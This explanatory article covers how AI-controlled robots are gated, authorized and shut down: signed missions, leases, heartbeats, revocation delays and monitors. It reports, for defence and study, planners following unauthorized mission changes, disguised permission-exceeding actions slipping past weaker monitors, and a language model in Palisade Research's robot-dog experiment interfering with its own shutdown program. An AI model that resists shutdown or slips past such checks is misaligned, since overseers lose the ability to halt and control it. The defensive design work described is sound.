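The plausible probabilities can differ from the logged frequencies by a total of at most

β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵐ − 2) × R/δ))

where n is the number of recorded uses of the action, m the number of possible outcomes, R the number of combinations of situation and action with more than one possible outcome, and δ the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. Suppose a robot's logs contain 1,000 handovers of medicine, all to the right patient. With two possible outcomes, ten combinations and δ = 0.05, β is 0.11. The method shifts half of this to the worst outcome, so it can certify only that the risk of a wrong handover is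 below 5.5 percent. With 100,000 handovers and no mistakes, the limit would be 0.55 percent.

Baheri and Wei built a gate from the logs of a scripted program and used it to check seven controllers, six of them based on language models. Each controller had 150 runs, some of which included an attack. Without the gate, the worst controller caused harm in 84.7 percent of its runs, but with it, none of the 1,050 runs ended in harm.

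The certificate depends on five assumptions:

- The chosen facts are enough to predict the next situation, so that earlier history makes no difference.
- Harm is permanent, so the calculation never counts a harmful run as safe again.
- The controller can always stop safely.
- An action has the same range of outcomes, with the same probabilities, whichever controller chose it.
- The engineers know every possible outcome of each action, although not how likely it is.

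Robots often violate the third assumption, as a humanoid does in mid-stride. The fourth is also harder to satisfy for robots. A computer deletes a file the same way whichever model issues the command, but a new action model may grip a cup differently and spill it more often. A robot's certificate could therefore remain valid after a change of planner, but not after a change in the model that carries out the movements. It would also need renewal if the robot got a new gripper or the hospital changed its definition of harm.

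### When the planner and the gate make the same mistake

A gate that uses a learned model may make the same mistakes as the planner. RoboGuard's tests used GPT-4o for both. If the model fails to recognize that two medicines are dangerous together, it may propose the combination as the planner and approve it as the gate. A safety controller's two channels can fail together in the same way if both run the same faulty program.

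RoboGuard handles attacks well because the gate's model never receives the user's prompt, so a story that misleads the planner doesn't reach the gate. In the designers' tests, even attackers who knew the gate's formulas and the robot's map succeeded in only 5.2 percent of attempts. But hiding the prompt doesn't help with missing knowledge or a wrong map. If the robot's camera system has misidentified bed 4 as bed 5, the planner and the gate both use the wrong label. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map.

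In LEASH, the planner and the decision model can come from different companies, which should make them less likely to make the same errors. They still share the camera images and the written rules, and the gates also receive the user's instruction. Zhu and colleagues report that over 99.9 percent of the actions that passed the action and commit gates were safe when GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol was the planner. But these planners rarely proposed anything unsafe, so even a gate that approved everything could have scored highly. A better test would count how many of the planner's unsafe proposals the gate stops.

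Fixed rules aren't affected by the planning model's misunderstandings, but they cover only what someone wrote down. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* argues that a gate for a robot with many different tasks may need an understanding of safety as broad as that range of tasks. That favours using a large model as the gate, but such models are trained on much the same material as the planner, so the two are more likely to make the same errors.

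For medicines, a hospital can reduce the overlap by giving the gate information that doesn't come from the planner or its camera. A separate scanner could read the barcodes on the cup and the patient's wristband, and a short program could compare them with the prescription and check that the delivery is part of a signed mission. These checks would stop the robot from giving bed 5's tablets to bed 4, regardless of either model's output from the image, but would not detect that the pharmacy had put the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled cup.

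## Granting permission for a task and a body

A barcode scanner can confirm that a cup of tablets belongs to the patient in bed 5, but not that anyone asked this robot to deliver it. Before obeying a command, a robot must check who is commanding it, whether that sender's authorization is genuine, and whether the authorization covers the command. The software on Boston Dynamics' Spot already checks who is in command, and two research designs from 2026 add most of the other checks.

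### One owner at a time

Suppose the hospital also has a Spot that inspects the boiler room. A technician's tablet and a program on a server can both send it commands. If the robot obeyed both, it might walk towards one goal and then turn back towards the other. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes how leases prevent this. A program must hold a lease to command the robot, and each part of the robot has only one owner at a time. An owner that stops renewing its lease can lose it to another program.

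A lease can cover the whole body or only the arm, the gripper or the legs, so one program could walk the robot while another turns a valve. The lease owner can delegate control through a sub-lease. For example, a program might pass control to Spot's navigation service, which passes it to the service that carries out movement commands.

Each lease carries a sequence of numbers. The first number rises with every new lease, and each sub-lease adds another number at the end. Suppose the tablet's latest command carries the sequence [5, 13]. The server program then takes over with a new lease, and its first command carries [6, 1]. The robot compares the two sequences from left to right and stops at the first difference, so the server's command is newer because 6 is greater than 5. The robot then rejects a delayed command from the tablet carrying [5, 14]. When the first numbers are equal, the next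 number that differs determines which command is newer, so [1, 2, 11] replaces [1, 2, 10].

Before accepting a command, Spot checks that the command's lease is valid for the parts involved and that no newer lease exists. Both checks concern ownership of the lease, which has no field for a destination, speed or task. Its owner can therefore send Spot towards a staircase or into the records room without breaking the lease rules. Programs that only read camera images don't need a lease.

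The lease system is also meant to prevent accidents more than deliberate interference. A program can forcibly take a lease from its current owner. Boston Dynamics tells developers to reserve this for a person who knows what they are taking control from, but an AI controller with access to the lease service could send the same request.

### A signed mission for one robot

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026) proposes a gate that compares each action with a mission that an authorized person has signed. The AI planner can propose any way of doing the job, but it can't change the mission. For the hospital robot's delivery of dressings, the mission's main fields might look like this.

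| Field | Example | What the gate would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Delivery robot 7 | The same mission on robot 8 |
| Actions and tools | Drive, carry, hand over | Recording video |
| Object | Box of dressings 4471 | Any other box |
| Places | Store room, corridor, room 12 | The records room |
| Limits | At most 1.5 m/s | A higher speed, even in an empty corridor |
| Conditions | Hand over only after scanning the label | Handing over an unscanned box |
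| Expiry | 14:30 | Any action after 14:30 |
| Single-use number | A random number for this mission | The same mission a second time |

A nurse doesn't have to fill in these fields by hand. The nurse makes the request in ordinary language, and a program called the mission compiler turns it into fields, possibly with a language model's help. If the request leaves the box or the room unclear, the compiler asks. Once the nurse has confirmed the result, the system signs it:

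σ = Sign(sk, H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))

- M is the mission, and Encode(M) turns it into a string of bytes that is always the same for the same mission.
- tag is a fixed label that marks the string as a robot mission, so that a signature for some other purpose won't work here, and ‖ joins the two.
- H is a hash function, which reduces the string to a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two missions with the same fingerprint.
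- sk is the nurse's secret key, and σ is the signature.

The robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If an intruder changes room 12 to room 13, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches.

For each action, the gate then works through these checks in order:

1. The signer's certificate is valid and the signature matches.
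2. The mission has all its fields and has not expired.
3. The robot's records do not show the mission as completed or revoked.
4. The mission names this robot.
5. The action, its object, its place and its limits fall within the mission.
6. Enough people have approved the action.

If only an approval is missing, the gate sends a request for it. If any other check fails, the gate refuses permission. Driving down a public corridor might need one approval, entering a restricted area two, and handling hazardous material more. The gate can verify the signature once at the start of a mission, and most of the remaining checks are quick lookups in lists.

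The robot needs a record of completed missions because a mission's signature stays mathematically valid after the delivery, so someone could otherwise send last week's mission again. These records have to survive a restart, like the refusals in persistent gating. If a technician restored the robot's storage from an old backup, completed missions could become active again.

The gate also tracks where each value came from. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor can set the destination, the object or the permission to record. Trusted sensors can update facts such as the robot's position. Text in a camera image, speech in the corridor and the AI's own output can influence the plan but can't alter the mission. Suppose a notice on the door says that room 12 is closed and deliveries should go to room 14. The notice may be true, and the AI may reasonably propose room 14, but the gate still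 rejects the change. The robot can't deliver the dressings until someone with authority, such as a nurse, signs a new version of the mission.

A separate safety gate must also accept each action before the robot carries it out, since an authorized movement can still be unsafe.

### What the 240 trials tested

Chepuri and Srivastava tried to make two language models, used as planners, depart from signed missions. The planners wrote proposals, and a gate program checked them. In 240 trials, the planners followed 109 unauthorized changes, and the gate rejected all 109. The trials used no robot or simulator.

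| Part of the mission that the change affected | Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it | Qwen2.5 7B followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, such as the destination | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Object | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Permitted area | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Numerical limits | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Who may give instructions | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Permitted tools and sensors | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All trials | 23 of 120 | 86 of 120 |

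Both are small models, well behind the best of late 2026, but the difference between them is still a good argument for keeping the authorization check outside the planner. A hospital that judged Claude Haiku 4.5 by how it handled destinations would have thought it reliable, yet it accepted the wrong object in most trials.

The 109 refusals are weaker evidence than 109 independent tests would be, because the gate follows fixed rules. If it rejects one delivery to the wrong room, it will reject later ones for the same reason. The trials do show that planners propose such actions, and that the program that translates their output into fields captured the changes. On a working robot, that translation is more likely to cause errors than the comparison. If the program gave two different movements the same name, the gate could approve the wrong one.

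In a separate test, the researchers wrote eleven unauthorized but physically harmless actions by hand, including reusing a finished mission and presenting one robot's mission to another. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven, as intended. The two gates together refused all eleven and accepted all seven legitimate actions. Seven is too few to estimate the false refusal rate well, since a rate of up to about 35 percent would be consistent with this result.

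Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that an attacker can get an unauthorized action past the gate only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same fingerprint. The proof assumes that the gate's program is correct, the keys are secret and the robot's information about its surroundings is accurate. If the robot's position estimate is off by one door, the gate can approve a handover in room 13 because its data puts the robot in room 12.

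### Which bodies an AI may use

A signed mission covers one task, but an AI controller may work for years, learn new skills and move to new machines. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a longer-lasting grant, called a boundary contract. The contract states what the AI is for, what it must not do, what authority and skills it has, and who may update it. It also contains the AI's embodiment rights, the list of bodies it may use. A public log stores a hash of the contract, so any change to the contract is visible.

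The AI can change without approval as long as it stays within the contract, and the system logs those changes. Any change that would widen the contract needs the operator's signature. Suppose the hospital's contract lists the twenty delivery robots, and the pharmacy buys a robot with two arms. The AI controller can't use the new robot until the operator has signed a contract that includes it, even if it could learn to operate the robot quickly. Replacing the model with one from another supplier also needs a signature.

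Embodiment rights therefore limit which robots a controller can switch to after someone halts one. The hospital's controller could not switch to the pharmacy robot, but it could still switch to any of the other nineteen delivery robots, because they are already on its list of permitted robots.

Qin and colleagues tie the grant to the contract because an AI that learns has no stable identifier of its own. A hash of its weights is out of date after the first update, and its behaviour doesn't reliably identify it either. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two models from different companies, gave identical answers to the team's 24 test questions. A robot that relied on those questions would not detect that a cloud provider had replaced one model with the other.

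The design depends above all on a reliable check of each action's effects. A monitor between the AI and the outside world has to determine what an action would read, write, change or spend, whatever the action is called. The hospital robot may have permission to press buttons so that it can use the lift. If it presses the start button on the pharmacy robot, the action is still called a button press, but the controller has started a body that isn't on its list.

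The team tested such monitors with 32 disguised attempts to exceed permissions, all in software. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let 75 percent through. Two that inspected the commands more closely let through 50 and 25 percent, and one that traced what each action touched as it ran let through none. The attempts included a type that the team already knew could defeat the simpler monitors, so the tracing monitor's perfect score is limited evidence that it would catch new types.

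Rice's theorem implies that no monitor can work out the effects of every possible program. Qin and colleagues therefore restrict the AI to a fixed set of structured actions whose effects the monitor can trace. They describe tracing the effects of open-ended actions as an unsolved problem. Physical actions are likely to be even harder to trace, because the monitor must identify from a camera or a map which machine a button belongs to, whereas a file has a definite name and location.

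Every command the AI sends to any body also has to pass through the monitor. A contract on the delivery robots' server doesn't protect a pharmacy robot that accepts commands from any program on the hospital network. Qin and colleagues, who built a research system with many of these parts, know of no end-to-end demonstration in which one AI has gone through learning, updates and a change of body under such rules.

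### Proving which robot this is

Authorizing one robot for a mission is useful only if another robot can't pass for it. China plans to require every humanoid to have a unique code that nobody can alter, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The requirement would be part of a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids. China's industry ministry announced its plan for the standard on 2 December 2026. The code is meant to help trace an incident to whoever is responsible, as Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*.

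The ministry is consulting until 9 December on whether to start the project, and no finished standard exists yet, according to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026). 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that the ministry has allowed 18 months for drafting, so the text might be ready around mid-2028.

A separate draft from November covers robots of every type, not only humanoids, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026). Manufacturers would have to give each robot a code before it leaves the factory and register it within 20 working days. 中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026) adds that the code would have to be stored digitally, appear in forms that people and machines can read, and last for the robot's whole life. A platform launched in May had already assigned codes to more than 28,000 humanoid robots, according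 to Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026).

Even a code that nobody can alter is easy to copy. Anyone who reads robot 7's code off its casing can type it into a message from robot 8. This hardly matters to an investigator who has the damaged robot, but a server that sends out missions needs stronger proof of the robot's identity. The server can send the robot a random number, which the robot signs with a secret key stored in a protected chip. The server then checks the signature with the robot's public key. According to Stan, one of the other eight mandatory standards that the ministry plans for humanoids concerns cryptography. That standard could cover such keys.

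Robot 7 also needs a trustworthy record of its identity, because the gate compares the name in the mission with the name of the machine it runs on. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest storing that identity in secure hardware and having each mission name the robot's capabilities. If a technician replaces a small gripper with a powerful arm, the robot's permanent code stays the same, but a mission written for the old gripper may no longer be appropriate.

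### When the grant itself is wrong

Narrow missions take staff time to approve. Twenty hospital robots making six deliveries an hour need 120 missions an hour. If a nurse spends ten seconds checking each one, that takes 20 minutes of every hour. Signing one mission per robot each morning, covering any box and any room on the ward, would be far quicker. But the gate would then accept a delivery to the wrong room as long as that room was on the ward.

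The hospital could instead let its task-management software sign each delivery, which Chepuri and Srivastava allow. Each mission could then stay narrow without taking up a nurse's time, but a mistake in that software would produce a faulty mission with a valid signature. Qin and colleagues warn that people who have to sign too often stop paying attention. They suggest a lighter approval for routine changes within limits agreed in advance, and a full signature for anything new. For the hospital, that might mean signing dressing deliveries automatically and requiring a nurse's signature for controlled drugs.

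A grant can also be too broad because someone forgot a condition. In an early test of AuthGuard-R, a planner proposed returning to base, and the gate accepted. The researchers had meant to allow this only when the battery was low, but the signed mission didn't include that condition. When they added it and submitted the same action again, the gate refused. The gate had correctly applied the mission it was given both times. Checking signatures would not have revealed the omission, so new missions need tests with actions that they ought to forbid.

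Shared keys weaken even a well-written grant. If all the nurses on a ward sign with one key, neither the robot nor an investigator reading the log can tell which nurse signed. Someone who steals the key can sign missions for every robot that accepts it, and replacing it interrupts everyone's work. A rule that requires two approvals offers little protection if both keys are on the same computer. If a manufacturer gives a whole fleet the same secret key, any robot in the fleet can authenticate as another. Separate keys for each person and each robot limit the damage, but they mean more keys to issue, replace and cancel.

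Finally, an authorized person can sign the wrong mission. Suppose a nurse confirms bed 4 when the tablets are for bed 5. The signature is genuine, the mission specifies the right robot, and the delivery is on time. Both gates accept it because the robot is doing what the nurse authorized. The compiler can make such mistakes less likely by showing the patient's name in large letters instead of a bed number. Comparing the mission with the prescription before the nurse signs would be a stronger check.

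## Revoking permission, and how long it takes

Suppose the nurse who confirmed bed 4 as the destination for bed 5's tablets notices the mistake when the robot is already in the corridor, and revokes the mission from the ward's computer. The robot keeps rolling until its gate detects the revocation and blocks the AI controller's commands. The fallback then brakes. The robot could travel a little over one metre or more than ninety, depending mainly on how the gate detects the revocation.

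### From the order to the last movement

The nurse's order first reaches the server that records the hospital's permissions. The server marks the mission as revoked and grants no further permissions under it. The robot doesn't slow down yet, because its gate holds a copy of the mission with a signature that is still valid.

When the gate receives the revocation, it has to reject new commands and discard those already queued. A chunk of 50 targets lasts one second, so a gate that blocked only new commands could let the robot roll another 1.5 metres on the old ones. Once the gate has emptied the queue, the robot needs its usual 0.90 metres to react and brake.

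The navigation software in *NavGPT-3* (2026) uses version numbers to reject old commands. Each permission to move has a number, and each command carries the number that was current when the AI issued it. Revoking or replacing a permission raises the number. If it rises from 8 to 9, a filter on the robot rejects every command marked 8, including waypoints already in the queue and late outputs from a slow model. If no command is valid, the filter sends a stop command. After a protective stop, the robot can move again only when the stop has been cleared, the software has fresh data about the surroundings and the controller has a new permission.

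Some movements last so long that a check at the start isn't enough. The leases in Zhu and colleagues' LEASH can cover a single action, but one action may take many seconds. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a 30-tonne excavator, using scripted commands in place of the language model that might direct it. The operator closed a dumping site while the excavator was already swinging or emptying a full bucket.

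A gate that checked permission only at the start let the excavator drop up to its full load of 1.23 cubic metres of soil on the closed site. A second gate, which checked every 10 milliseconds during the movement, prevented all dumping if the operator closed the site before the bucket began to empty. If the operator closed it later, up to 0.33 cubic metres landed there, including soil that was already falling.

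The frequent checks made detection almost immediate, but stopping the machine took much longer. A swinging excavator needed up to 2.1 seconds to settle and could turn another 33 degrees in that time. The simulation also paused the excavator while the software calculated how to stop, which typically took 0.14 seconds. A real excavator would keep swinging during the calculation.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues found another gap between approval and the start of a movement. In one test, the operator closed the site half a second after the gate had approved the dump and about half a second before the excavator began. One gate ran its full checks only at approval. At the start, it confirmed only that the approval was genuine, unexpired and unused, so the excavator dumped the whole load at the closed site. The improved gate checked the current permission again at the start and held the load until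 the site reopened.

### Four ways to end a permission

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compared four ways to revoke software agents' credentials. A credential is digital proof of a permission, such as a signed token.

- With a pushed notice, the authority sends a message to the holder as soon as it revokes the credential.
- With a check before use, the holder asks the authority whether the credential is still valid. In the simulation it asks at intervals and relies on the last answer in between.
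- With a timed lease, the credential expires after a fixed time, and the authority simply doesn't renew it.
- With an operation budget, the credential covers a fixed number of operations, after which the holder has to ask for a new one.

For each method, Parakhin calculated the largest number of unauthorized operations, meaning those that an agent can still carry out after the authority has revoked its credential. The formulas use these symbols:

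- v is the agent's speed, in operations per tick. A tick is the simulation's unit of time.
- Δnet is the time a message takes to cross the network.
- Δcheck is the time between two checks.
- TTL, short for time to live, is the length of the lease.
- n is the number of operations in the budget.

The main test had one agent that carried out 100 operations per tick. The authority revoked its credential at the very start.

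| Method | Upper limit | Settings | Unauthorized operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed notice | v × Δnet | Δnet = 5 ticks | 500 |
| Check before use | v × (Δnet + Δcheck) | Δnet = 1 tick, Δcheck = 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Timed lease | v × TTL | TTL = 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Operation budget | n | n = 50 | 50 |

The comparison slightly favours checking before use, because the calculation for that method uses a network delay of one tick instead of the five specified in the scenario. With five ticks the limit would be 2,800. All ten runs gave identical results because the agent's speed and the delays never varied. The exact match with the formulas therefore confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence about real networks, where delays vary and messages get lost.

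The ranking of the methods also depends on the settings. In a second test, ten much slower agents passed permissions down a chain, and the average number of unauthorized operations ranged from 15 with the pushed notice to 35 with the periodic check. In a third test, the system itself revoked credentials when agents began to behave suspiciously. The periodic check allowed about 11 unauthorized operations and the budget 16, while the pushed notice allowed 108. The lease allowed almost 3,000 because it was ten times as long as the simulation and never expired.

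A small budget slows the holder down because it has to request new credentials more often. Parakhin estimates that 2 percent of operations require a round trip to the authority with a budget of 50, and 10 percent with a budget of 10.

### The same delays in metres

On a robot, the useful measure is how far it travels after someone revokes its permission. At a constant speed this is:

distance = speed × longest delay before braking + stopping distance

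The hospital robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and needs 0.90 metres to stop.

| Method | Longest delay | Distance with a working network | Distance without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed notice that takes 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1.20 m | No limit |
| Check every 0.5 s, plus the same 0.2 s | 0.7 s | 1.95 m | No limit, unless a failed check counts as a refusal |
| Lease of 2 s | 2 s | 3.90 m | 3.90 m |
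| Token valid for 60 s | 60 s | 90.9 m | 90.9 m |

A 60-second token is short-lived by the standards of office software, where a person clicking once a second could take 60 actions before it expires. In the same time, a robot on a hospital ward could reach almost any bed.

The pushed notice stops the robot in the shortest distance as long as the network works. If the robot loses radio contact in a lift, the notice never arrives, and with the notice alone, nothing on the robot limits how far it goes. The lease still expires, because expiry depends only on a clock in the robot. If a hospital used both, the robot would normally stop within 1.20 metres, and within 3.90 metres if the notice got lost.

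An operation budget also works without a network, but it limits distance only if each operation has a limited effect. If the gate accepts 50 more commands and each can move the robot at most 3 centimetres, the robot travels at most 1.5 metres before it brakes, or 2.40 metres including braking. If a single command can be "drive to room 12", 50 of them could take the robot all over the hospital. A speed command without a time limit doesn't limit distance either, because the robot keeps moving at that speed until another command arrives.

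In *AgenticJevNav* (2026), each command to the navigation robot expires after 250 milliseconds, and the permission for a whole movement, such as driving forward a set distance, expires after 12 seconds. At its top speed of 0.3 metres per second, the robot can travel up to 7.5 centimetres on one command and 3.6 metres on one permission, not counting braking distance.

Budgets suit software agents better than robots. An agent that becomes a hundred times faster does a hundred times as much before a lease runs out, unless a budget limits its actions. A robot's motors already limit its speed, so a time limit is enough to limit distance. A budget also doesn't run out while a robot stands still, so a robot that parks in the evening with 50 commands left could use them the next morning, even though the hospital revoked its permission overnight.

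Time limits and budgets don't account for how much harm each operation can do. Parakhin points out that a hostile agent could choose the most damaging operations within its budget. The hospital robot could hand over the wrong tablets in a single operation, so the gate should check with the server again just before a handover, when the robot is standing still and can wait for a reply.

### How Spot uses heartbeats

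Spot's software stop combines a pushed notice with an expiring permission. One or more programs outside the robot, called endpoints, have to keep sending it messages. A program first tells the robot how many endpoints to expect and how long each may stay silent. Each endpoint then registers and checks in regularly. Boston Dynamics calls these steps configuration, registration and check-in.

The robot allows motor power only while every endpoint has checked in within its timeout and none has ordered a stop. A stop order sent in a check-in works like a pushed notice, and a timeout works like an expired lease. Replacing the configuration clears the robot's record of all endpoints, which also cuts the power at once.

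Each check-in includes a challenge and a response, so a program can't pass by repeating an old message. The robot sends a number, and the endpoint returns it with every bit flipped, so 0110 becomes 1001. A wrong response doesn't restart the timeout.

The exchange shows that a working program recently received a message from the robot. It doesn't show who runs the program, because reversing digits requires no secret key. It also doesn't show that a person is watching, because a technician can start an endpoint and go home while the program keeps checking in all night. If the heartbeat is meant to show that a person still consents, the program has to depend on something the person does, such as holding down a switch.

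The length of the timeout matters as much as the exchange. Spot's firmware, the software built into its electronics, directly monitors one type of endpoint, with a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. At that maximum, an endpoint could crash just after checking in at noon and the robot would not react until about six the next morning. A developer can instead choose a timeout of a few seconds, so a hospital should ask how long a robot's timeout is as well as whether it has a heartbeat.

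Versions 3.3 and later of Spot's software let an operator run the robot without the software stop. A lost connection then doesn't trigger that stop, so something else has to end the robot's movement.

Spot's lease does not fill that gap by itself. A lease becomes stale when its owner stops renewing it, but Boston Dynamics' description does not mention the robot stopping when this happens. If the owner reconnects before another program takes the lease, the lease becomes fresh again. Staleness changes who can take control next, but the last command may still be running.

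Boston Dynamics advises developers to send short-lived commands and keep repeating them, so that the robot stops when the program fails. If a developer sends a single command for a long walk and doesn't use the software stop, the robot may finish the walk with nobody in control.

### Who may renew a lease, and whose clock counts

A lease limits an AI controller only if something other than the controller renews it, as the supervisor does in *Physical AI*, because a model that is stuck in a loop or taken over by an intruder may keep producing unwanted commands. In *AgenticJevNav*, time spent waiting for the network doesn't extend the lease. Otherwise, a slow connection would lengthen the robot's permission when a revocation was least likely to get through.

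The supervisor's program must also check whether the mission is still valid before each renewal, because automatic renewal would show only that the server is running.

The robot and the server must also agree on when the lease has ended. If they disagree, the robot should stop first. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, gives a rule that ensures this for programs on computing clusters. The holder asks for a lease by sending a heartbeat and calculates the end of the lease from the moment it sent that message:

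end of lease = time the heartbeat was sent + length of the lease − safety margin

Suppose the hospital robot sends a heartbeat at 10.00 seconds. The server receives it at 10.15 and grants a 2-second lease, which expires on the server at 12.15. The reply reaches the robot at 10.30. If the robot counted 2 seconds from the reply, it would keep going until 12.30, 0.15 seconds after the lease expired on the server. Under Metere's rule, the robot counts from when it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a margin. With a margin of 0.1 seconds, its lease ends at 11.90. However long the messages take, the robot's lease ends before the server's.

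The margin covers errors in the robot's clock. If the clock runs slow, the 1.9 seconds it measures take longer than 1.9 actual seconds. They would reach 2 seconds only if the clock were 5 percent slow, and ordinary quartz clocks are thousands of times more accurate than that.

The rule needs only a clock that measures elapsed time. If the lease instead expired at a set time of day, such as 14:30:02, the two clocks would have to agree, and anyone who could set the robot's clock back could prolong the lease. Metere uses a monotonic clock, which only counts forward and is unaffected by changes to the time of day. Such a clock may start again from zero after a restart, so a robot should treat every lease from before the restart as expired.

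Metere works for the company that makes this system and tested it with simulations and AI agents, not robots. A supervising program checks each lease ten times a second and pauses the supervised program when the lease runs out. In one test, someone removed the security device that held the keys for 16 programs, and the system shut down all 16, the first within 0.3 seconds.

A robot needs time to brake, whereas a paused simulation stops immediately. The hospital robot that gives up its lease at 11.90 keeps rolling until about 13.00, but the lease expires on the server at 12.15. If the server then sends another robot into the corridor, the two could collide. The margin should therefore include the 1.1 seconds the robot needs to stop. With a margin of 1.2 seconds, it starts braking at 10.80 and stops by 11.90.

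This leaves only 0.8 seconds of driving for each 2-second lease. If the robot sends a heartbeat every 0.2 seconds and each reply takes 0.3 seconds, it can lose one heartbeat and still receive the next reply in time, but it brakes if it loses two in a row. The hospital can choose a longer lease to avoid such stops, but each extra second adds as much as 1.5 metres to the distance the robot can travel after a revocation.

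*RegenHarness* (2026), a design for the software around a robot's AI, keeps its leases on a single computer. For several robots, it calls for leases in a shared external system, with explicit rules for clocks and the order of events.

### What a revoked credential leaves behind

A revocation can also come too late to stop actions the AI controller has already started. Before the nurse revoked the mission, the controller might have placed a second delivery in the fleet's queue, passed a permission to the program that runs the lifts, and sent a command that an automatic door had accepted. The queue, the lift program and the door might not check the original credential again.

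*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that the effect of a revocation depends on how far an operation has got. The hospital can delete a delivery that is still in the queue and stop a robot in the corridor, but revocation has no effect once the patient in bed 4 has swallowed the tablets, and it can't take back information that someone has already received. A nurse who revokes one robot's mission and gives the job to another also has to find out whether the first robot has already handed over the dose, because otherwise the patient may get it twice.

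Old commands can run after a robot regains its permission. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system through which AI agents operate phones and other devices, reports a test on Android devices. In six runs, the server replaced a device's credential while a command was queued. None of the six commands ran while the device had only the old credential, but all six ran after someone paired the device again.

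That is convenient on a phone if the owner still wants the setting changed. But with a hospital robot, a nurse might sign a correct mission to bed 5 and find that the robot first completes the old delivery to bed 4. The version numbers in *NavGPT-3* prevent this because each new permission has a new number, which the old commands don't match.

Permissions that the AI controller has passed on need to expire too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) requires any credential that an agent obtains under a lease to expire no later than the lease itself. The issuer enforces this, so it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Riskier permissions also get shorter leases. An agent can hold permission to read files for 60 minutes but to change them for only 20.

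*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another approach, a heartbeat, in which delegated credentials remain valid only while the program that passed them on keeps proving that it is active. If the hospital shuts that program down, the permissions it gave to the lift and the door lapse after a limited time. This requires reliable clocks and secure keys.

### Proving that nothing is left

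An operator who has revoked a permission may want proof that nothing can still act on it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs do not prove this. Even after the AI controller confirms that it has cancelled the job, the server revokes the token, and the program that started the job exits, a message the program sent earlier may still be waiting in another system's queue, and that system can act on it an hour later.

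Zhu and Wang's September 2026 design revokes permission starting at the root, the original grant from which the other permissions derive. The server first ends the root, so nobody can create new permissions from it. Then every place where an action could take effect installs a fence, a rule that rejects anything still relying on the old root. Finally, the system accounts for every task, credential and message that depended on the root. Once all three steps are complete, the permission has reached what Zhu and Wang call root-scoped quiescence.

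A checking program gives one of three verdicts:

- Quiescent means that every registered system has installed its fence and nothing is unaccounted for.
- Not quiescent means that the program has found something that could still act, such as an open task.
- Indeterminate means that evidence is missing, for example because one system doesn't answer.

A verdict never becomes positive just because time has passed without an answer. If the lift's computer is offline, the verdict is still indeterminate after a day, because the computer may still have a command in its queue.

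The design can also let work continue after a permission is revoked if a second, independent permission covers it. If the pharmacy and the ward have each authorized the same delivery, revoking the ward's permission need not stop it. But the system has to explicitly move the delivery to the pharmacy's permission and check that this permission is sufficient. If the delivery required both approvals, revoking either one ends it.

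Zhu and Wang tested the design with 17 cases, all of which gave the expected result.

| What the case tested | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the task, nothing more | 2 | A late action still went through |
| Ending the root without a fence | 1 | A late action still went through; not quiescent |
| Ending the root and installing a fence | 2 | The fence rejected the late action; quiescent |
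| The same, after a restart or with a program using outdated information | 2 | The fence rejected the late action; quiescent |
| Moving work to a second valid permission | 1 | The work continued; quiescent |
| Actions accepted shortly before the fence | 1 | Quiescent once both actions were accounted for |
| An open task or a message still on its way | 2 | Not quiescent |
| A missing fence or a system that gives no information | 2 | Indeterminate |
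| Altered, reused or incomplete records and permissions | 4 | Misuse rejected |

The first three rows of the table contain the most useful result. In each of those five cases, the same kind of action was already scheduled, and only the fence stopped it. Telling the program to cancel or ending the original permission did not stop the action. For a robot, the check therefore has to be where a command takes effect, at the motors, the door or the gripper.

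The tests ran on one computer with harmless records in place of real actions, so they show that the logic works but not that a hospital's lifts and doors would support it. The guarantee also covers only registered systems, so if the hospital forgets to register the automatic door, a quiescent verdict doesn't apply to it.

Zhu and Wang exclude physical movement from the guarantee. The checker could correctly report that the old permission can no longer start anything new while the robot is still braking, or while a command accepted before the fence is still running. To confirm that the robot has stopped, the hospital needs a measurement from the robot itself, such as a zero reading from its wheel sensors.

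### When the model is stored on the robot

A robot with its own copy of the AI model can keep moving after the hospital has shut down its servers and cancelled every network credential. An order to delete the model has to reach the robot, and a program on the robot has to carry it out. Even then, other copies of the model may exist.

Revocation works in this case only if the gate in front of the motors checks the permission. The gate then blocks every command the model sends without a valid lease. *HearthNet* (2026) describes a smart-home system with this kind of gate, a small program in front of each device that rejects any command whose lease is missing, expired or meant for something else, whichever AI agent sent it. Switching a lamp is much simpler than driving a robot, but the check would be the same.

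The gate needs its own memory and clock, and the AI controller must not be able to write to either. If the model's software checked the lease, changing one line could disable the check. The language model in Palisade Research's robot-dog experiment interfered with a shutdown program that it could edit, and it could do the same to a lease check stored there. The key that signs renewals should stay off the robot, so that the gate can verify a renewal but nothing on the robot can create one.

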